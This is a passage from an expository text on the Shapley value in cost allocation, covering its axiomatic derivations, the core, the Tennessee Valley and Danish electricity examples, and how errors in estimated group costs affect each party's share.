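The Shapley charges for each possible set of participants, in millions of dollars, are:

| Towns taking part | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.3 | 4.0 | – |
| A and C | 6.5 | – | 1.5 |
| B and C | – | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| A, B and C | 6.033 | 3.533 | 1.033 |

B's presence lowers A's bill from 6.5 million to 6.033 million, a drop of 0.467 million. A's presence lowers B's bill by the same amount, from 4.0 million to 3.533 million. B and C also lower each other's bills by 0.467 million, and A and C lower each other's by 0.267 million.

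The condition is enough to determine the charges. A town by itself pays its stand-alone cost, and two towns must save equal amounts, which gives the first three rows. For all three towns, balanced contributions requires

x_A − 6.5 = x_B − 4.0 and x_A − 6.3 = x_C − 1.3.

B therefore pays 2.5 million less than A, and C pays 5.0 million less than A. Since the charges add up to 10.6 million, A pays (10.6 + 2.5 + 5.0)/3 = 6.033 million. The same calculation works for larger groups, one size at a time.

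The towns can check this condition without referring to incremental costs, so it can help answer a complaint that one partner is doing all the giving. But the condition compares gains in dollars. A and C save each other the same $267,000, although A's bill is almost six times C's, and C might argue that savings should be proportional to the bills. Myerson acknowledges that requiring equal gains means comparing one person's benefit with another's, and also considers fixed weights for the comparison. Each set of weights also leads to a single rule.

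### Last-in charges that cover the cost

Charging each town the cost it adds by joining last raises only 8.2 of the 10.6 million dollars. In *Potential, Value, and Consistency* (1989), Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell remove this shortfall by replacing each group's cost with another number, its *potential*. They choose the potentials so that the last-in charges calculated from them cover the actual cost of every group. They proved that only one set of potentials does this, and that the resulting charges are the Shapley value.

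Hart (1994), in *The Harsanyi Value*, gives the calculation. The potential of the empty group is zero. For any other group S with s members,

P(S) = [c(S) + sum of the potentials of S with one member removed] / s.

A single town's potential is its stand-alone cost. The others, in millions of dollars, are:

- AB: (10.3 + 6.5 + 4.2)/2 = 10.5
- AC: (8.0 + 6.5 + 1.5)/2 = 8.0
- BC: (5.3 + 4.2 + 1.5)/2 = 5.5
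- ABC: (10.6 + 10.5 + 8.0 + 5.5)/3 = 11.533

Each town pays the difference between the last figure and the potential of the other two towns:

- A: 11.533 − 5.5 = 6.033
- B: 11.533 − 8.0 = 3.533
- C: 11.533 − 10.5 = 1.033

The potential of 11.533 million dollars is a device for calculation, not an amount that anyone spends or pays. It equals the sum of the Harsanyi terms, each divided by the size of its group. It is convenient when the participants might change, because the same seven numbers give every possible bill. If A drops out, for example, B owes 5.5 − 1.5 = 4.0 million and C owes 5.5 − 4.2 = 1.3 million.

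### Paying one town's share and starting again

Suppose C agrees to its charge of 1.033 million dollars, and A and B then ask the planner to recalculate what they owe. If the same rule now gave different charges, one of them would want to reopen the agreement. *Consistency* requires the new charges to match the old ones.

The recalculation requires a cost table for A and B that accounts for C's payment, and there is more than one way to construct it. Hart and Mas-Colell assume that the remaining towns always cooperate with C, but that C's charge depends on which towns take part. B's new stand-alone cost is therefore the 5.3 million cost of serving B and C, minus the 1.3 million that C would pay if only those two shared a plant.

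The version that singles out the nucleolus instead keeps C's charge at its final amount and lets each remaining town choose whether to cooperate with C. B can supply itself for 4.2 million, or cooperate with C for 5.3 − 1.033 = 4.267 million, so its new stand-alone cost is 4.2 million. When the original charges are the Shapley charges, the two versions give these results in millions of dollars:

| | C's charge recalculated for each group | C's charge fixed, cooperation optional |
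|---|---|---|
| Cost of A alone | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Cost of B alone | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Cost of A and B | 9.567 | 9.567 |
| New charge for A | 6.033 | 5.933 |
| New charge for B | 3.533 | 3.633 |

The Shapley value passes only the test in the middle column, and the nucleolus passes the one on the right. After C pays its nucleolus charge of 0.967 million, the recalculation leaves A's charge at 5.967 million and B's at 3.667 million.

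Both rules split the saving equally between two players. With more players, the rules differ in what the remaining players may assume about the one who has paid. If C has a contract for a fixed payment, the nucleolus version describes the options of A and B better. If the towns have agreed to recalculate everyone's share whenever the membership changes, Hart and Mas-Colell's version is more appropriate.

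*A Survey of Consistency Properties in Cooperative Game Theory* (Driessen, 1991) presents another test that singles out the Shapley value, due to the mathematician A. I. Sobolev. It keeps C's charge fixed but averages the cost of cooperating with C, net of that charge, and the cost of going without C. A's cost alone is then (8.0 − 1.033 + 6.5)/2 = 6.733 million, and B's is 4.233 million. Splitting the saving equally again gives the Shapley charges of 6.033 and 3.533 million. Whether a rule is consistent therefore depends on how the costs are recalculated.

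### A sure charge in place of bargaining

Managers could also bargain over their charges instead of using a formula, but bargaining is costly. In *Shapley Value as Applied to Cost Allocation*, Roth and Verrecchia (1979) propose the Shapley value as a substitute. They interpret it as a *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount that a manager considers just as good as the uncertain result of bargaining.

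Gary Biddle and Richard Steinberg set out the assumptions in a chapter of Young's volume. A manager must be indifferent to taking part when there is nothing for the division to gain or lose, and must also be neutral toward two kinds of risk:

- **Ordinary risk:** The manager is indifferent between not knowing which of several cost tables will apply and facing their average for certain.
- **Strategic risk:** The manager is indifferent between bargaining with others over a benefit, with r managers in all, and receiving 1/r of it for certain.

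Roth (1977), in *The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility*, proved that the Shapley value measures what taking part in a game is worth to a player if and only if the player is neutral toward both ordinary risk, which comes from chance events such as lotteries, and strategic risk, which comes from interacting with other players.

Neutrality toward ordinary risk serves the same purpose as additivity. A manager who dislikes this risk would pay extra to learn the cost table in advance, and so would value an uncertain project at less than the average of its possible values.

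Roth and Verrecchia also allow for managers who are not neutral toward strategic risk, by replacing 1/r with another fraction. In the waterworks example, A and B save 0.4 million dollars as a pair, B and C save another 0.4 million, and cooperation among all three adds 0.8 million. A neutral manager of A would settle for half of the saving with B and a third of the three-way saving, or 0.467 million. Suppose instead that every manager expects to do badly in bargaining and would settle for 40 percent of a pair's saving and 25 percent of the three-way saving. A and C would each accept a saving of 0.36 million, and B would accept 0.52 million. These savings total 1.24 million of the 1.6 million available, so the charges the managers would accept exceed the bill by 0.36 million.

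All three would still prefer the Shapley charges to bargaining, since each saves more than the minimum it would accept. But if A's manager were more confident, and expected 60 percent of the pair's saving and 45 percent of the three-way saving, bargaining would be worth 0.60 million to A, and the manager would turn down the 0.467 million on offer. Biddle and Steinberg cite critics who doubt that managers often see themselves as equals in bargaining. A manager with a strong outside offer, or more patience, has little reason to see the others as equals.

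Kargin (2005), in *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value*, proposes a measure of strategic risk for checking how reliable the value is in a cost allocation. The standard deviation of the incremental costs over the six orders of joining gives a rough sense of this risk. It is about 0.54 million dollars for both A and C, which is 9 percent of A's charge but 52 percent of C's, so replacing an uncertain charge with its average probably matters more to C.

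### How far these arguments are independent

The arguments for the Shapley value from these different conditions have a good deal in common, because each treats the players equally at some point. Young assumes symmetry, Myerson equates gains in dollars, and Roth and Verrecchia give each of r bargainers 1/r. Hart and Mas-Colell's consistency result starts from an equal split between two players, and their paper also obtains weighted Shapley values from the same kind of consistency. A town that wants population to count can therefore make the same objection to all of them.

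The derivations also all need the cost of every group. Even balanced contributions, which is defined without incremental costs, compares each town's bill with what the town would pay in a smaller group, and the bills in that smaller group have to cover its cost. If the engineers' estimate for the group of A and C is wrong, the Shapley charges are wrong whichever derivation is used.

Strong monotonicity comes closest to assuming its conclusion, because it lets a charge depend only on incremental costs and leaves open only how to weight them. Balanced contributions seems to add more, because it starts from the bills and replaces both additivity and symmetry with a comparison that two towns can make themselves. *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees* addresses a different concern, that the usual axioms apply to costs nobody will ever face, by deriving the same rule from conditions stated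 only for runways.

These results make the Shapley value harder to reject. Someone who objects to additivity and prefers another symmetric rule that covers the cost must also accept that a player's charge can rise when none of its incremental costs do. Biddle and Steinberg cite a suggestion that managers may agree more easily on axioms than on a method. Having several sets of axioms gives them more chances to agree.

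Some researchers deliberately relax these conditions. René van den Brink and Yukihiko Funaki (2025) survey ways to combine the Shapley value with equal division. An equal mixture of the two would charge A about 4.78 million dollars, B 3.53 million and C 2.28 million. This rule is symmetric and additive, and it covers the total cost, but it violates strong monotonicity because half of any increase in B's own costs would be divided equally among all three towns. It would also charge C about 0.78 million dollars more than its own plant would cost.

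## Testing whether a group would pay less on its own

Two towns may save by leaving a joint project together even when neither would save by leaving alone. Suppose A, B and C paid 6.4, 4.1 and 0.1 million dollars for the waterworks. Each would pay less than it would alone, but A and B would together pay 10.5 million, when they could supply themselves from a shared plant for 10.3 million.

The *core* is the set of divisions that give no group such a reason to leave. For a division to be in the core, the charges must add up to the total cost, and every group S must pay no more than its stand-alone cost:

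sum of the charges to the members of S ≤ c(S).

With three towns there are six such groups, the three single towns and the three pairs, and each pays less under the Shapley charges than it would on its own. A and B together pay 9.57 million dollars instead of 10.3 million, A and C pay 7.07 million instead of 8.0 million, and B and C pay 4.57 million instead of 5.3 million.

### One test in two forms

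Young pairs this stand-alone test, which gives groups an incentive to cooperate, with an *incremental cost test*. The second test prevents one group from subsidizing another by requiring every group to pay at least what it adds to the cost of serving everyone else.

If the charges add up to the total cost, a division that passes the stand-alone test also passes the incremental test, and vice versa. When a group S pays at most c(S), the players outside S pay the rest of the bill, which is at least c(N) − c(S), the amount they add to the cost of serving S. The same reasoning works in reverse, so the stand-alone test for any group is equivalent to the incremental test for everyone outside it. In the example above, A and B overpay by 0.2 million dollars because C adds 0.3 million to the cost and pays only 0.1 million.

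If costs are subadditive, the Shapley value never charges a single player more than its stand-alone cost c(i), because joining a group never adds more than c(i) to the group's cost. Without subadditivity, a player can be charged more than c(i). *Core nonemptiness for 2/3-convex games* (2026) gives an example, stated in gains instead of costs, in which two players must pay to coordinate if they work without the third. The Shapley value gives each of these two players −1/6, although either could get zero alone.

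For some cost functions, no division is in the core. In Young's example with three identical players, any two can be served for 7 and all three for 11. If each pair pays at most 7, the three pairs' payments add up to at most 21. That sum counts every player twice, so the three players together pay at most 10.5, which is less than the 11 needed.

Olga Bondareva and Shapley found the general condition for a nonempty core in the 1960s. *Core Stability of the Shapley Value for Cooperative Games* (Abe and Nakada, 2021) starts from this condition. Each group gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that, for each player, the weights of the groups containing that player add up to 1. The core is nonempty if and only if, for every such choice of weights, the weighted sum of the groups' costs is at least c(N). Giving each pair a weight of 1/2 produces the 10.5 in Young's example.

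### Why concave costs are enough

When costs are concave, there is no need to test each group separately. Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, showed that the Shapley value then lies at the center of the core, which means no group would pay less on its own. The proof appeared in a journal in 1971.

The Shapley value passes this test when the cost function is concave. It charges each player the average, over all orders of joining, of the cost that player adds. In any one order, when a member of a group S joins, the players already present are the earlier members of S and perhaps some outsiders. Under concavity, the outsiders can lower but never raise the cost the member adds, so each member pays no more than it would if S had joined in the same sequence without them. The payments without outsiders add up to c(S), so S pays at most c(S) in every order, and therefore on average.

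The theorem is most useful when there are too many groups to list. The Birmingham runway served 13,572 landings, but its costs are concave because the extra runway an aircraft needs can't grow as others join. Therefore, no group of landings would cost less on its own than it is charged.

Passing the test does not remove the incentive to join late. Lim (2026), in *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths*, studies players who have committed to joining eventually but may let someone else go first. If each player pays its incremental cost on joining and costs are concave, some player gains by waiting unless cooperation saves nothing.

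Lim's remedy is to divide the cost of each growing group among its members and adjust their payments whenever someone joins. If each group of towns used its Shapley charges, A would first pay 6.5 million dollars. When B joined, B would pay 4.0 million and A would get 0.2 million back. When C joined, C would pay 1.03 million, of which A would get 0.27 million and B 0.47 million. Each town ends up paying its Shapley charge regardless of the order in which they join, so it has no reason to wait.

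### The Tennessee Valley figures

Young applies the test to the Tennessee Valley Authority's costs for navigation, flood control and power, taken from Ransmeier's 1942 study. The joint project costs 412,584 thousand dollars. Navigation adds 163,520 if it joins first, 160,781 after flood control, 128,725 after power and 45,214 after both. Its share is therefore

163,520/3 + 160,781/6 + 128,725/6 + 45,214/3 = 117,829.

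The same calculation gives 100,756.5 for flood control and 193,998.5 for power. The table compares what each group pays with its stand-alone cost, all in thousands of dollars. The last column shows the charges if the total rises to 515,000.

| Group | Stand-alone cost | Pays at a total of 412,584 | Pays at a total of 515,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 163,520 | 117,829 | 151,968 |
| Flood control | 140,826 | 100,756.5 | 134,895 |
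| Power | 250,096 | 193,998.5 | 228,137 |
| Navigation and flood control | 301,607 | 218,585.5 | 286,863 |
| Navigation and power | 378,821 | 311,827.5 | 380,105 |
| Flood control and power | 367,370 | 294,755 | 363,032 |

At the original total, every group pays much less than its stand-alone cost. Young then supposes that the joint project runs over budget, to 515,000, while the other six figures stay the same. In each order, the overrun of 102,416 is charged only to the purpose that joins last. Each purpose joins last in a third of the orders, so each pays a third of the overrun, or 34,139.

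Navigation and power together now pay 380,105, which is 1,284 more than a project for just those two would cost. This means flood control pays 1,284 less than the 136,179 it adds to the cost of their project. There are still other ways to divide the cost so that no group would pay less on its own. For example, the planner could charge flood control 1,284 more and take half of that off each of the other two bills.

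To find where the Shapley value starts to fail, let T be the total cost. Navigation and power together pay

311,827.5 + (2/3)(T − 412,584),

which reaches their stand-alone cost of 378,821 when T is about 513,074. The other groups reach their limits at higher totals. Divisions that pass continue to exist up to 519,647, the cost of building for flood control separately and for navigation and power together. Above that, the charges cannot cover the total unless flood control or the other pair overpays.

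| Total cost, in thousands of dollars | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to 496,095 | Costs are concave, so the Shapley value passes |
| 496,095 to 513,074 | Costs are not concave, but the Shapley value still passes |
| 513,074 to 519,647 | Some divisions pass, but the Shapley value fails |
| Above 519,647 | No division passes |

The second row shows that concavity is sufficient but not necessary. Abe and Nakada describe a weaker sufficient condition, *average convexity*. For costs, it requires that the sum of the costs each member of a group would add by joining last, counted over those same members, not rise when outsiders join the group. This condition guarantees that the Shapley value passes the test up to a total of about 506,501. Abe and Nakada also derive an exact condition, but a planner who already has the cost of every group can check the charges against those costs.

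In this example, the Shapley value fails the test only when the joint project is barely worth building. In the third row, the joint project saves at most 6,573 compared with building for flood control separately, or about 1.3 percent of the joint project's cost. If the joint project cost more than 519,647, a planner would build the two separate projects instead, and the total would stay at 519,647 under the least-cost convention.

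These limits depend on Young's assumption that the overrun affects only the joint project. That might be true of a problem with the foundations of the highest dam, but a rise in the price of concrete would make the alternatives more expensive too. If it raised all seven costs by the same percentage, every charge would rise by that percentage and the Shapley value would still pass the test.

### Whether a small participant should pay as much

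Dividing an overrun equally can seem unfair to small participants. Suppose the plant for all three towns costs $0.9 million more than expected, while the costs of serving smaller groups stay the same. Each town then pays $0.3 million more, which raises A's bill by 5 percent and C's by 29 percent.

One answer is that C is as responsible for this overrun as A. The extra cost arises only if all three towns take part, so any one of them could prevent it by staying out, whatever its size. This holds only if the overrun is confined to the full project. If the money went on a pipe that A and B would need even without C, the cost of serving A and B also rises by 0.9 million. The Shapley value then charges A and B 0.45 million each for the overrun and C nothing. A small participant with a large share of an overrun should therefore ask which smaller projects would have had the same overrun.

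Dehez showed that when players are weighted, they share an additional fixed cost in proportion to their weights. This does not show that weighting the towns by size would help here, because such a fixed cost arises as soon as any of the players concerned takes part, whereas this overrun arises only when they all do.

Because of that difference, weights can put the small town at a disadvantage. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, Kalai and Samet's facility method puts C last with probability 7/12, so C would pay 58 percent of the overrun. If the planner instead applied the weights to the Harsanyi terms, C would pay a sixth of it.

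In the Tennessee Valley example, reducing the smallest participant's share would make the failure worse. Flood control has the lowest stand-alone cost, and when the total cost is 515,000, it already pays less than the cost it adds. Charging it less would make navigation and power overpay by even more.

### A conflict between the core and monotonicity

A planner could use a rule that always chooses a division in the core when one exists. In *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, Young proved that with five or more players no such rule can also be *monotonic*, meaning that a rise in one group's cost never lowers the charge to any of its members. The Shapley value meets this condition, which is weaker than strong monotonicity.

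Young's proof uses five players and these costs:

| Group | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 2, 4 and 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 9 | 12 |
| All five | 11 | 12 |

Before the change, any group not listed costs as much as the cheapest listed group that contains it. Each player belongs to exactly three of the first five groups, so if none of those groups pays more than its cost, three times the total bill is at most 3 + 3 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 33. The total is 11, so each of the five groups must pay exactly its cost. The only charges that meet this condition are 0, 1, 2, 7 and 1 for players 1 to 5.

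After the change, the same argument leaves only the charges 3, 0, 0, 6 and 3. These charges pass the test only if the groups {1, 4, 5} and {1, 3, 4, 5} also cost 12, up from 9 and 11. Player 4 belongs to every group whose cost has risen, yet its charge falls from 7 to 6. Any rule that stays in the core must lower player 4's charge in this way, so it cannot be monotonic.

In *Core and monotonic allocation methods*, Housman and Clark (1998) extended the result to four players. For three players, they found infinitely many monotonic rules that stay in the core, so the conflict doesn't arise for three towns or three purposes of a dam.

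Izquierdo and Rafels, in *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games*, prove the four-player result with an example about savings. Players 1 and 2 can each form a pair with 3 or 4. Suppose the pairs 1–3 and 2–4 save 3 each, while 1–4 and 2–3 save 2 each. All four players together save 6 by forming the two better pairs, but any three save only 3 because one of them has no partner.

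Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 find a way to save 6 without player 4. In the core, player 4 then gets nothing. Player 1 must get at least 2 and player 2 at least 3, since they could save those amounts with player 4. That leaves at most 1 for player 3. A monotonic rule cannot give player 3 less after the improvement than before, so player 3 must have received at most 1 before. The same argument applies to the other three groups of three, so each of the four players received at most 1. But they had 6 to divide, so no rule can satisfy both conditions.

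Izquierdo and Rafels also show that the conflict remains if a rule may offer several divisions. The conflict disappears under a weaker requirement, that nobody's charge falls when the total cost overruns. *Aggregate monotonic stable single‐valued solutions for cooperative games* (2012) proves that, for any number of players, some rule meets this requirement and chooses a division in the core whenever one exists. Such a rule could divide the Tennessee Valley overrun without lowering anyone's charge or charging any group more than it would pay on its own.

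When all possible cost functions are concave, the Shapley value is both monotonic and in the core. The planner has to choose between the two conditions only if costs may stop being concave. For that case, Izquierdo and Rafels quote the game theorist Michael Maschler, who advises giving up the core, at least sometimes, if monotonicity is essential for incentives.

### Electricity imbalances in Denmark

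Eriksen and Kazempour (*Sharing the Gains of Aggregation*, 2026) tested the Shapley value on costs that are not concave, using data from 19 customers of Reel, a Danish electricity supplier. In their model, each customer has a contract for a share of a solar plant's output, and the supplier trades an estimate of the remaining surplus or shortfall a day ahead. Any difference between the estimate and the actual surplus or shortfall is an *imbalance*.

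A customer's imbalance costs money only if it adds to the imbalance of the whole power system. When the system is short of power, customers who use more than expected pay a penalty, while those who use less neither pay nor earn anything extra. Pooling saves money because one customer's surplus can cancel another's shortfall.

To see why these costs are not concave, suppose the system is short and the penalty is €10 per megawatt-hour. A small group is short by 2 megawatt-hours, while a larger group that includes it has a surplus of 1. A new customer with a surplus of 1 would save the small group €10 but the larger group nothing, so the customer's incremental cost rises from −€10 to zero as the group grows.

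Eriksen and Kazempour calculated costs for all 8,784 hours of 2024 from recorded consumption, solar output and prices. Nineteen customers can form 524,287 groups, but a computer can find each group's cost by adding up its members' imbalances and applying the prices. The imbalances of all 19 together cost €179,981, 10 percent less than the customers would have paid separately.

Under the Shapley value, no group would have paid less on its own, but the smallest saving for any group was only €3.2. No division of the cost could have made the smallest saving larger than €14.6, which is what the nucleolus achieved, since it makes that saving as large as possible. In contrast, dividing the cost in proportion to electricity use charged one group €32,486 more than it would have paid on its own, and charged some customers more than twice what they would have paid alone.

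In this setting, at least one way of dividing the cost always passes the test, even though costs are not concave. The supplier can charge customers for shortfalls and credit them for surpluses, both at the price that applies to the whole pool's imbalance. No group then pays more than it would on its own, because a separate group would pay the same penalty for a net shortfall but earn nothing for a net surplus. If the pool as a whole owes no penalty, no customer pays anything.

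The Shapley value's €3.2 margin comes from one year's data, so the rule could fail the test in a different year. However, a group that left would have to pay another company to manage its imbalances, and the study does not include that fee. A group might therefore stay even if the rule failed the test by a small amount.

### When leaving is not an option

How much a failure matters depends on what the overcharged group can do about it. Young considers the core especially important for regulated utilities. If a utility earns more from some of its services than they would cost to provide separately, a competitor can offer those services for less and still make a profit. The utility would then have to provide its remaining services at a loss.

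Insurance pools among companies or countries also depend on voluntary membership. In *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools*, Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026) prove that the core of such a pool is never empty if all its members are risk-averse. They also ask whether existing members would lose when a new one joins. This can happen if the pool recalculates the Shapley value each time. In Young's example with three identical players, two players pay 3.5 each, but all three pay 3.67 each if the third joins, even though serving them together costs 2 less than serving the newcomer separately.

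Young puts more weight on monotonicity when a firm divides costs among its divisions, because the divisions usually cannot leave and the firm recalculates their charges regularly. When independent parties divide costs only once and the costs are not concave, Young suggests a rule that stays in the core may be better.

One federal corporation owned the Tennessee Valley dams, so navigation, flood control and power could not leave the project. Cost overruns also often come to light after construction has begun, when a separate project may no longer be possible. Overcharging navigation and power by $1.28 million would therefore not have broken up the project, but the extra charge would have subsidized flood control, partly at the expense of electricity customers.

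## When the cost of each group has to be estimated

If the three towns build the joint plant, an auditor can check its cost of 10.6 million dollars against the invoices, but not the estimate of 10.3 million for a plant serving only A and B, because nobody will build that plant. In the Skåne study, 62 of the 63 cost figures cannot be checked for the same reason.

Engineers or accountants have to estimate these costs. Housman (2001) notes in *Linear and symmetric allocation methods for partially defined cooperative games* that each estimate may need its own extensive study. Biddle and Steinberg observe in Young's volume that accountants insist on verifiable data because they can be held legally liable for the accuracy of financial statements. Cost estimates for an unbuilt plant can't meet that standard, although firms' internal charges are subject to less strict standards.

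The last chapter of the same volume, by Norio Okada, describes how costs were divided for the Sameura Dam, which Japan built between 1963 and 1970, and what ad hoc assumptions the analysis needed. Young calls the chapter a sobering antidote to the theory, which "often takes the problem of estimating the relevant data for granted." The Japanese planners used the SCRB method. For a dam with five purposes, the Shapley value needs 31 cost figures, while the SCRB method needs 11: the cost of each purpose alone, the cost of the project without each purpose, and the total.

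The parties have reason to dispute these estimates even if everyone is honest. A town pays more when the groups it belongs to look expensive and less when the groups it doesn't belong to look expensive. Town C therefore gains from a low estimate for its own plant and a high one for a plant serving A and B, while A and B would like the second figure to be low. Since no one will build either plant, experience can't settle the argument. (A town might also misstate its costs on purpose, which is a separate problem.)

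### How one error spreads

Suppose an engineer overstates the cost of a group S by an amount e. S contains s of the n players, and s is less than n because the total cost is known. The weights in the standard formula determine how the error changes each player's share.

Of the n! orders, c(S) raises a member's incremental cost in the (s − 1)!(n − s)! orders in which that member completes the group. It lowers an outsider's incremental cost in the s!(n − s − 1)! orders in which that outsider joins right after S. The error therefore changes the shares as follows:

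- each member of S: + e(s − 1)!(n − s)!/n!
- each outsider: − e·s!(n − s − 1)!/n!

If the engineer overstates A's stand-alone cost by 0.6 million dollars, A's share rises by 0.6 × 2/6 = 0.2 million, and B and C each pay 0.1 million less. The charges still add up to 10.6 million, so checking that they cover the full cost does not reveal the mistake.

In total, the error moves e × s!(n − s)!/n! from the outsiders to the members. This is e divided by the number of groups of that size, so an error matters most in very small and very large groups. With six players, as in Skåne, an overestimate of one million crowns has these effects, in thousands of crowns:

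| Units in the group | Groups of that size | Each member pays | Each outsider pays | Total moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | +167 | −33 | 167 |
| 2 | 15 | +33 | −17 | 67 |
| 3 | 20 | +17 | −17 | 50 |
| 4 | 15 | +17 | −33 | 67 |
| 5 | 6 | +33 | −167 | 167 |

An error in the estimated cost of serving Lund alone, or of serving the other five units without Lund, changes Lund's share ten times as much as an equal error in the estimated cost of any group of three.

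One mistake can also affect several entries in the table. The cheapest way to supply A and C is with two separate plants, so c(AC) is the sum of their stand-alone costs. If the engineer overstates the cost of A's own plant by 0.6 million, c(AC) is also too high by 0.6 million. The error in c(AC) adds 0.1 million each to the shares of A and C and takes 0.2 million off B's. Together, the two errors make A overpay by 0.3 million and B underpay by 0.3 million, while C's bill is correct. Nine of the fifteen pairs in the Skåne table are also sums of stand-alone costs, so the six stand-alone estimates have more influence there than the table above suggests.

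### Many errors at once

If every figure except the total may be wrong by up to e in either direction, a player's share is furthest off when the estimates for all its own groups err one way and the estimates for all other groups err the other way. For any size from 1 to n − 1, the groups that contain the player have a combined weight of 1/n in its share, and the groups that don't contain it have a combined weight of −1/n. Each size can therefore contribute an error of 2e/n. There are n − 1 sizes, so the largest possible error is

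(n − 1) × 2e/n = (2 − 2/n)e.

With three towns and e = 0.5 million dollars, this comes to 0.667 million. C's calculated share is 1.033 million, so its true share could be anywhere from 0.37 to 1.70 million. An error of a given size is a greater risk for small players, since half a million is less than 5 percent of the cost of a plant for A and B but a third of the cost of C's own plant.

Some of those combinations are impossible. If C's own plant costs 2.0 million and A's costs 6.0 million, the least cost of serving both can't be 8.5 million. The least cost of serving A and B also can't be more than the 10.6 million cost of the plant that serves all three, provided that A and B could build that plant for themselves. Ruling out tables that break these conditions takes only some arithmetic and narrows C's range to between 0.43 and 1.60 million, which is still wide.

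Independent errors partly cancel. If each of the six estimates has a standard deviation of 0.5 million and the errors are independent, the standard deviation of C's share is 0.29 million, less than half the worst case. With six players it would be 0.15 million, because each share then averages over more figures. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* studies a related case, in which randomness in the underlying data gives each group a random value, and describes the shares by their mean and variance. Because a share is a weighted sum of the group costs, it is correct on average if the cost estimates are.

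However, cost estimates are often biased, and defining c(S) as the least cost adds a bias of its own. Suppose a group has two possible designs that would each cost 10, and an engineer independently estimates each at 9 or 11 with equal probability. The lower estimate is 9 three times out of four, so a planner who picks the design with the lower estimate records a cost of 9.5 on average. The more possible designs a group has, the more its cost will tend to be underestimated.

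Another bias arises when planners replace the estimated total with the actual cost but don't update the other estimates. Suppose higher prices add 10 percent to all seven costs, so that A should pay 6.64 million dollars and C 1.14 million. If the planners update only the total, A pays 6.39 million and C pays 1.39 million, so the largest town pays a quarter of a million dollars too little and the smallest pays that much too much. Estimating all the costs at the same prices avoids this bias.

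### Learning from groups that did form

In some settings, different groups form from day to day and their costs are recorded. *Statistical Cost Sharing* (Balkanski, Syed and Vassilvitskii, 2017) gives the example of dividing a phone's battery drain among several apps running at once. Apps share hardware, so if two of them need the phone's location at nearly the same time, the GPS sensor has to run only once. A log can show which apps were running and how much power the phone used, but not how much it would have used over the same period with a different set of apps.

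The planner therefore can't sample orders at random and has to work with whatever groups happened to occur. A natural estimate for an app is the average cost of the observed groups that include it minus the average cost of those that don't. This requires the apps to start and stop independently of one another. If people mostly read mail while the screen is at full brightness, the method will attribute some of the screen's power to the mail app.

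Even with independent apps, the estimate generally does not approach the Shapley value. If every possible group is equally likely, including the empty one, the method gives 6.1 million dollars for town A, 3.6 million for B and 1.1 million for C, or 10.8 million in total. These figures are too high because the method weights the incremental costs incorrectly. Under the Shapley value, a town is equally likely to join first, second or third, so exactly one of the other two towns is already present a third of the time. In this sample, exactly one is present half the time.

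The mismatch grows with the number of players. If there are 100 apps and each group is equally likely, about 96 percent of the groups contain between 40 and 60 apps. The Shapley value gives those sizes only about a fifth of the weight. It gives about a quarter to groups of 25 or fewer, which make up less than one in a million of the sample. Balkanski and colleagues show that sampling works if you first draw a size at random and then draw a group of that size, because all sizes are then equally common. But someone analyzing a log can't choose which groups appear in it. Reweighting the observed groups can correct the mismatch in principle, though it may take exponentially many observations.

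How much this matters depends on how far incremental costs fall as groups grow. Balkanski and colleagues measure this by the *curvature* κ of a concave cost function in which adding players never lowers the cost. It is the smallest number for which every player's last-in cost is at least (1 − κ) times its stand-alone cost. When all groups are equally likely, multiplying the difference in averages by

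(2 − κ) / (2√(1 − κ))

gives an estimate that is, apart from a small sampling error, at least √(1 − κ) times the true share and at most the true share divided by √(1 − κ). The number of observations this takes grows only polynomially with the number of players.

If every player adds at least 81 percent of its stand-alone cost when it joins last, √(1 − κ) is at least 0.9 and the estimate is between 90 and 111 percent of the true share, which would be accurate enough for many bills. But one player whose last-in cost is low relative to its stand-alone cost weakens the guarantee for everyone. Town C adds 1.5 million dollars alone and 0.3 million after the others, a ratio of 0.2. In a large problem with the same curvature, the estimate could be anywhere between 45 and 224 percent of the true share. Balkanski and colleagues prove that no other method can guarantee a better estimate from such a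 sample. They construct two cost functions that agree on nearly all medium-sized groups but give one player very different costs in small and large groups.

At Birmingham Airport, one more landing of any listed type adds nothing to the cost if all the other landings are already included, so the curvature is 1 and the guarantee disappears. Runway costs are *coverage functions*, in which a group pays for every item that at least one of its members needs. Balkanski and colleagues prove that no method can estimate the shares for all such functions to within any fixed factor from the costs of equally likely groups.

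To see why, suppose 50 of the 100 apps need the GPS sensor and the other 50 need the radio. One component uses 1 unit of power and the other uses 9, but the log doesn't record which. A random group almost always includes apps of both kinds and so uses 10 units. The chance that it lacks one kind is less than one in 500 trillion. Each app's share is 0.02 if its component uses 1 unit and 0.18 if it uses 9, and the log contains practically no evidence about which share is correct.

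A computer can still learn this cost function in the usual statistical sense by predicting 10 every time, which is almost always right. So a model's accuracy on typical groups is not evidence that it gives the right shares. The useful check is how well it predicts the costs of very small groups and of groups that lack only a few players. If experiments are possible, even one can be more informative than a long log. Here, running only the GPS apps for an hour would settle the question.

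The same log is more informative about whether any group pays too much. If the core is not empty, an analyst can choose charges that cover the total and leave no observed group paying more than it cost. Balkanski and colleagues show that under these charges, most future groups from the same source will probably not pay more than they cost. To keep the share of overcharged groups below δ, the number of observations has to grow in proportion to n/δ². The guarantee does not cover every group, and when all groups are equally likely to be observed, no method can rule out that some unusual group is paying nearly twice its stand-alone cost.

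### A substitute based on observed use

Since the Shapley value can be impossible to estimate from a log, Balkanski and colleagues propose a different rule, the *data-dependent Shapley value*. It divides the cost of each observed group equally among its members and averages over the observations. If Pr(S) is the proportion of observations in which group S occurs, then

share of i = sum of Pr(S) × c(S)/s, over every group S that contains i.

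This is the only rule that meets four axioms modeled on Shapley's, but each of them now refers to the data:

| Shapley's axiom | Data-dependent version |
|---|---|
| The charges add up to the cost of the full group | The charges add up to the average cost of the observed groups |
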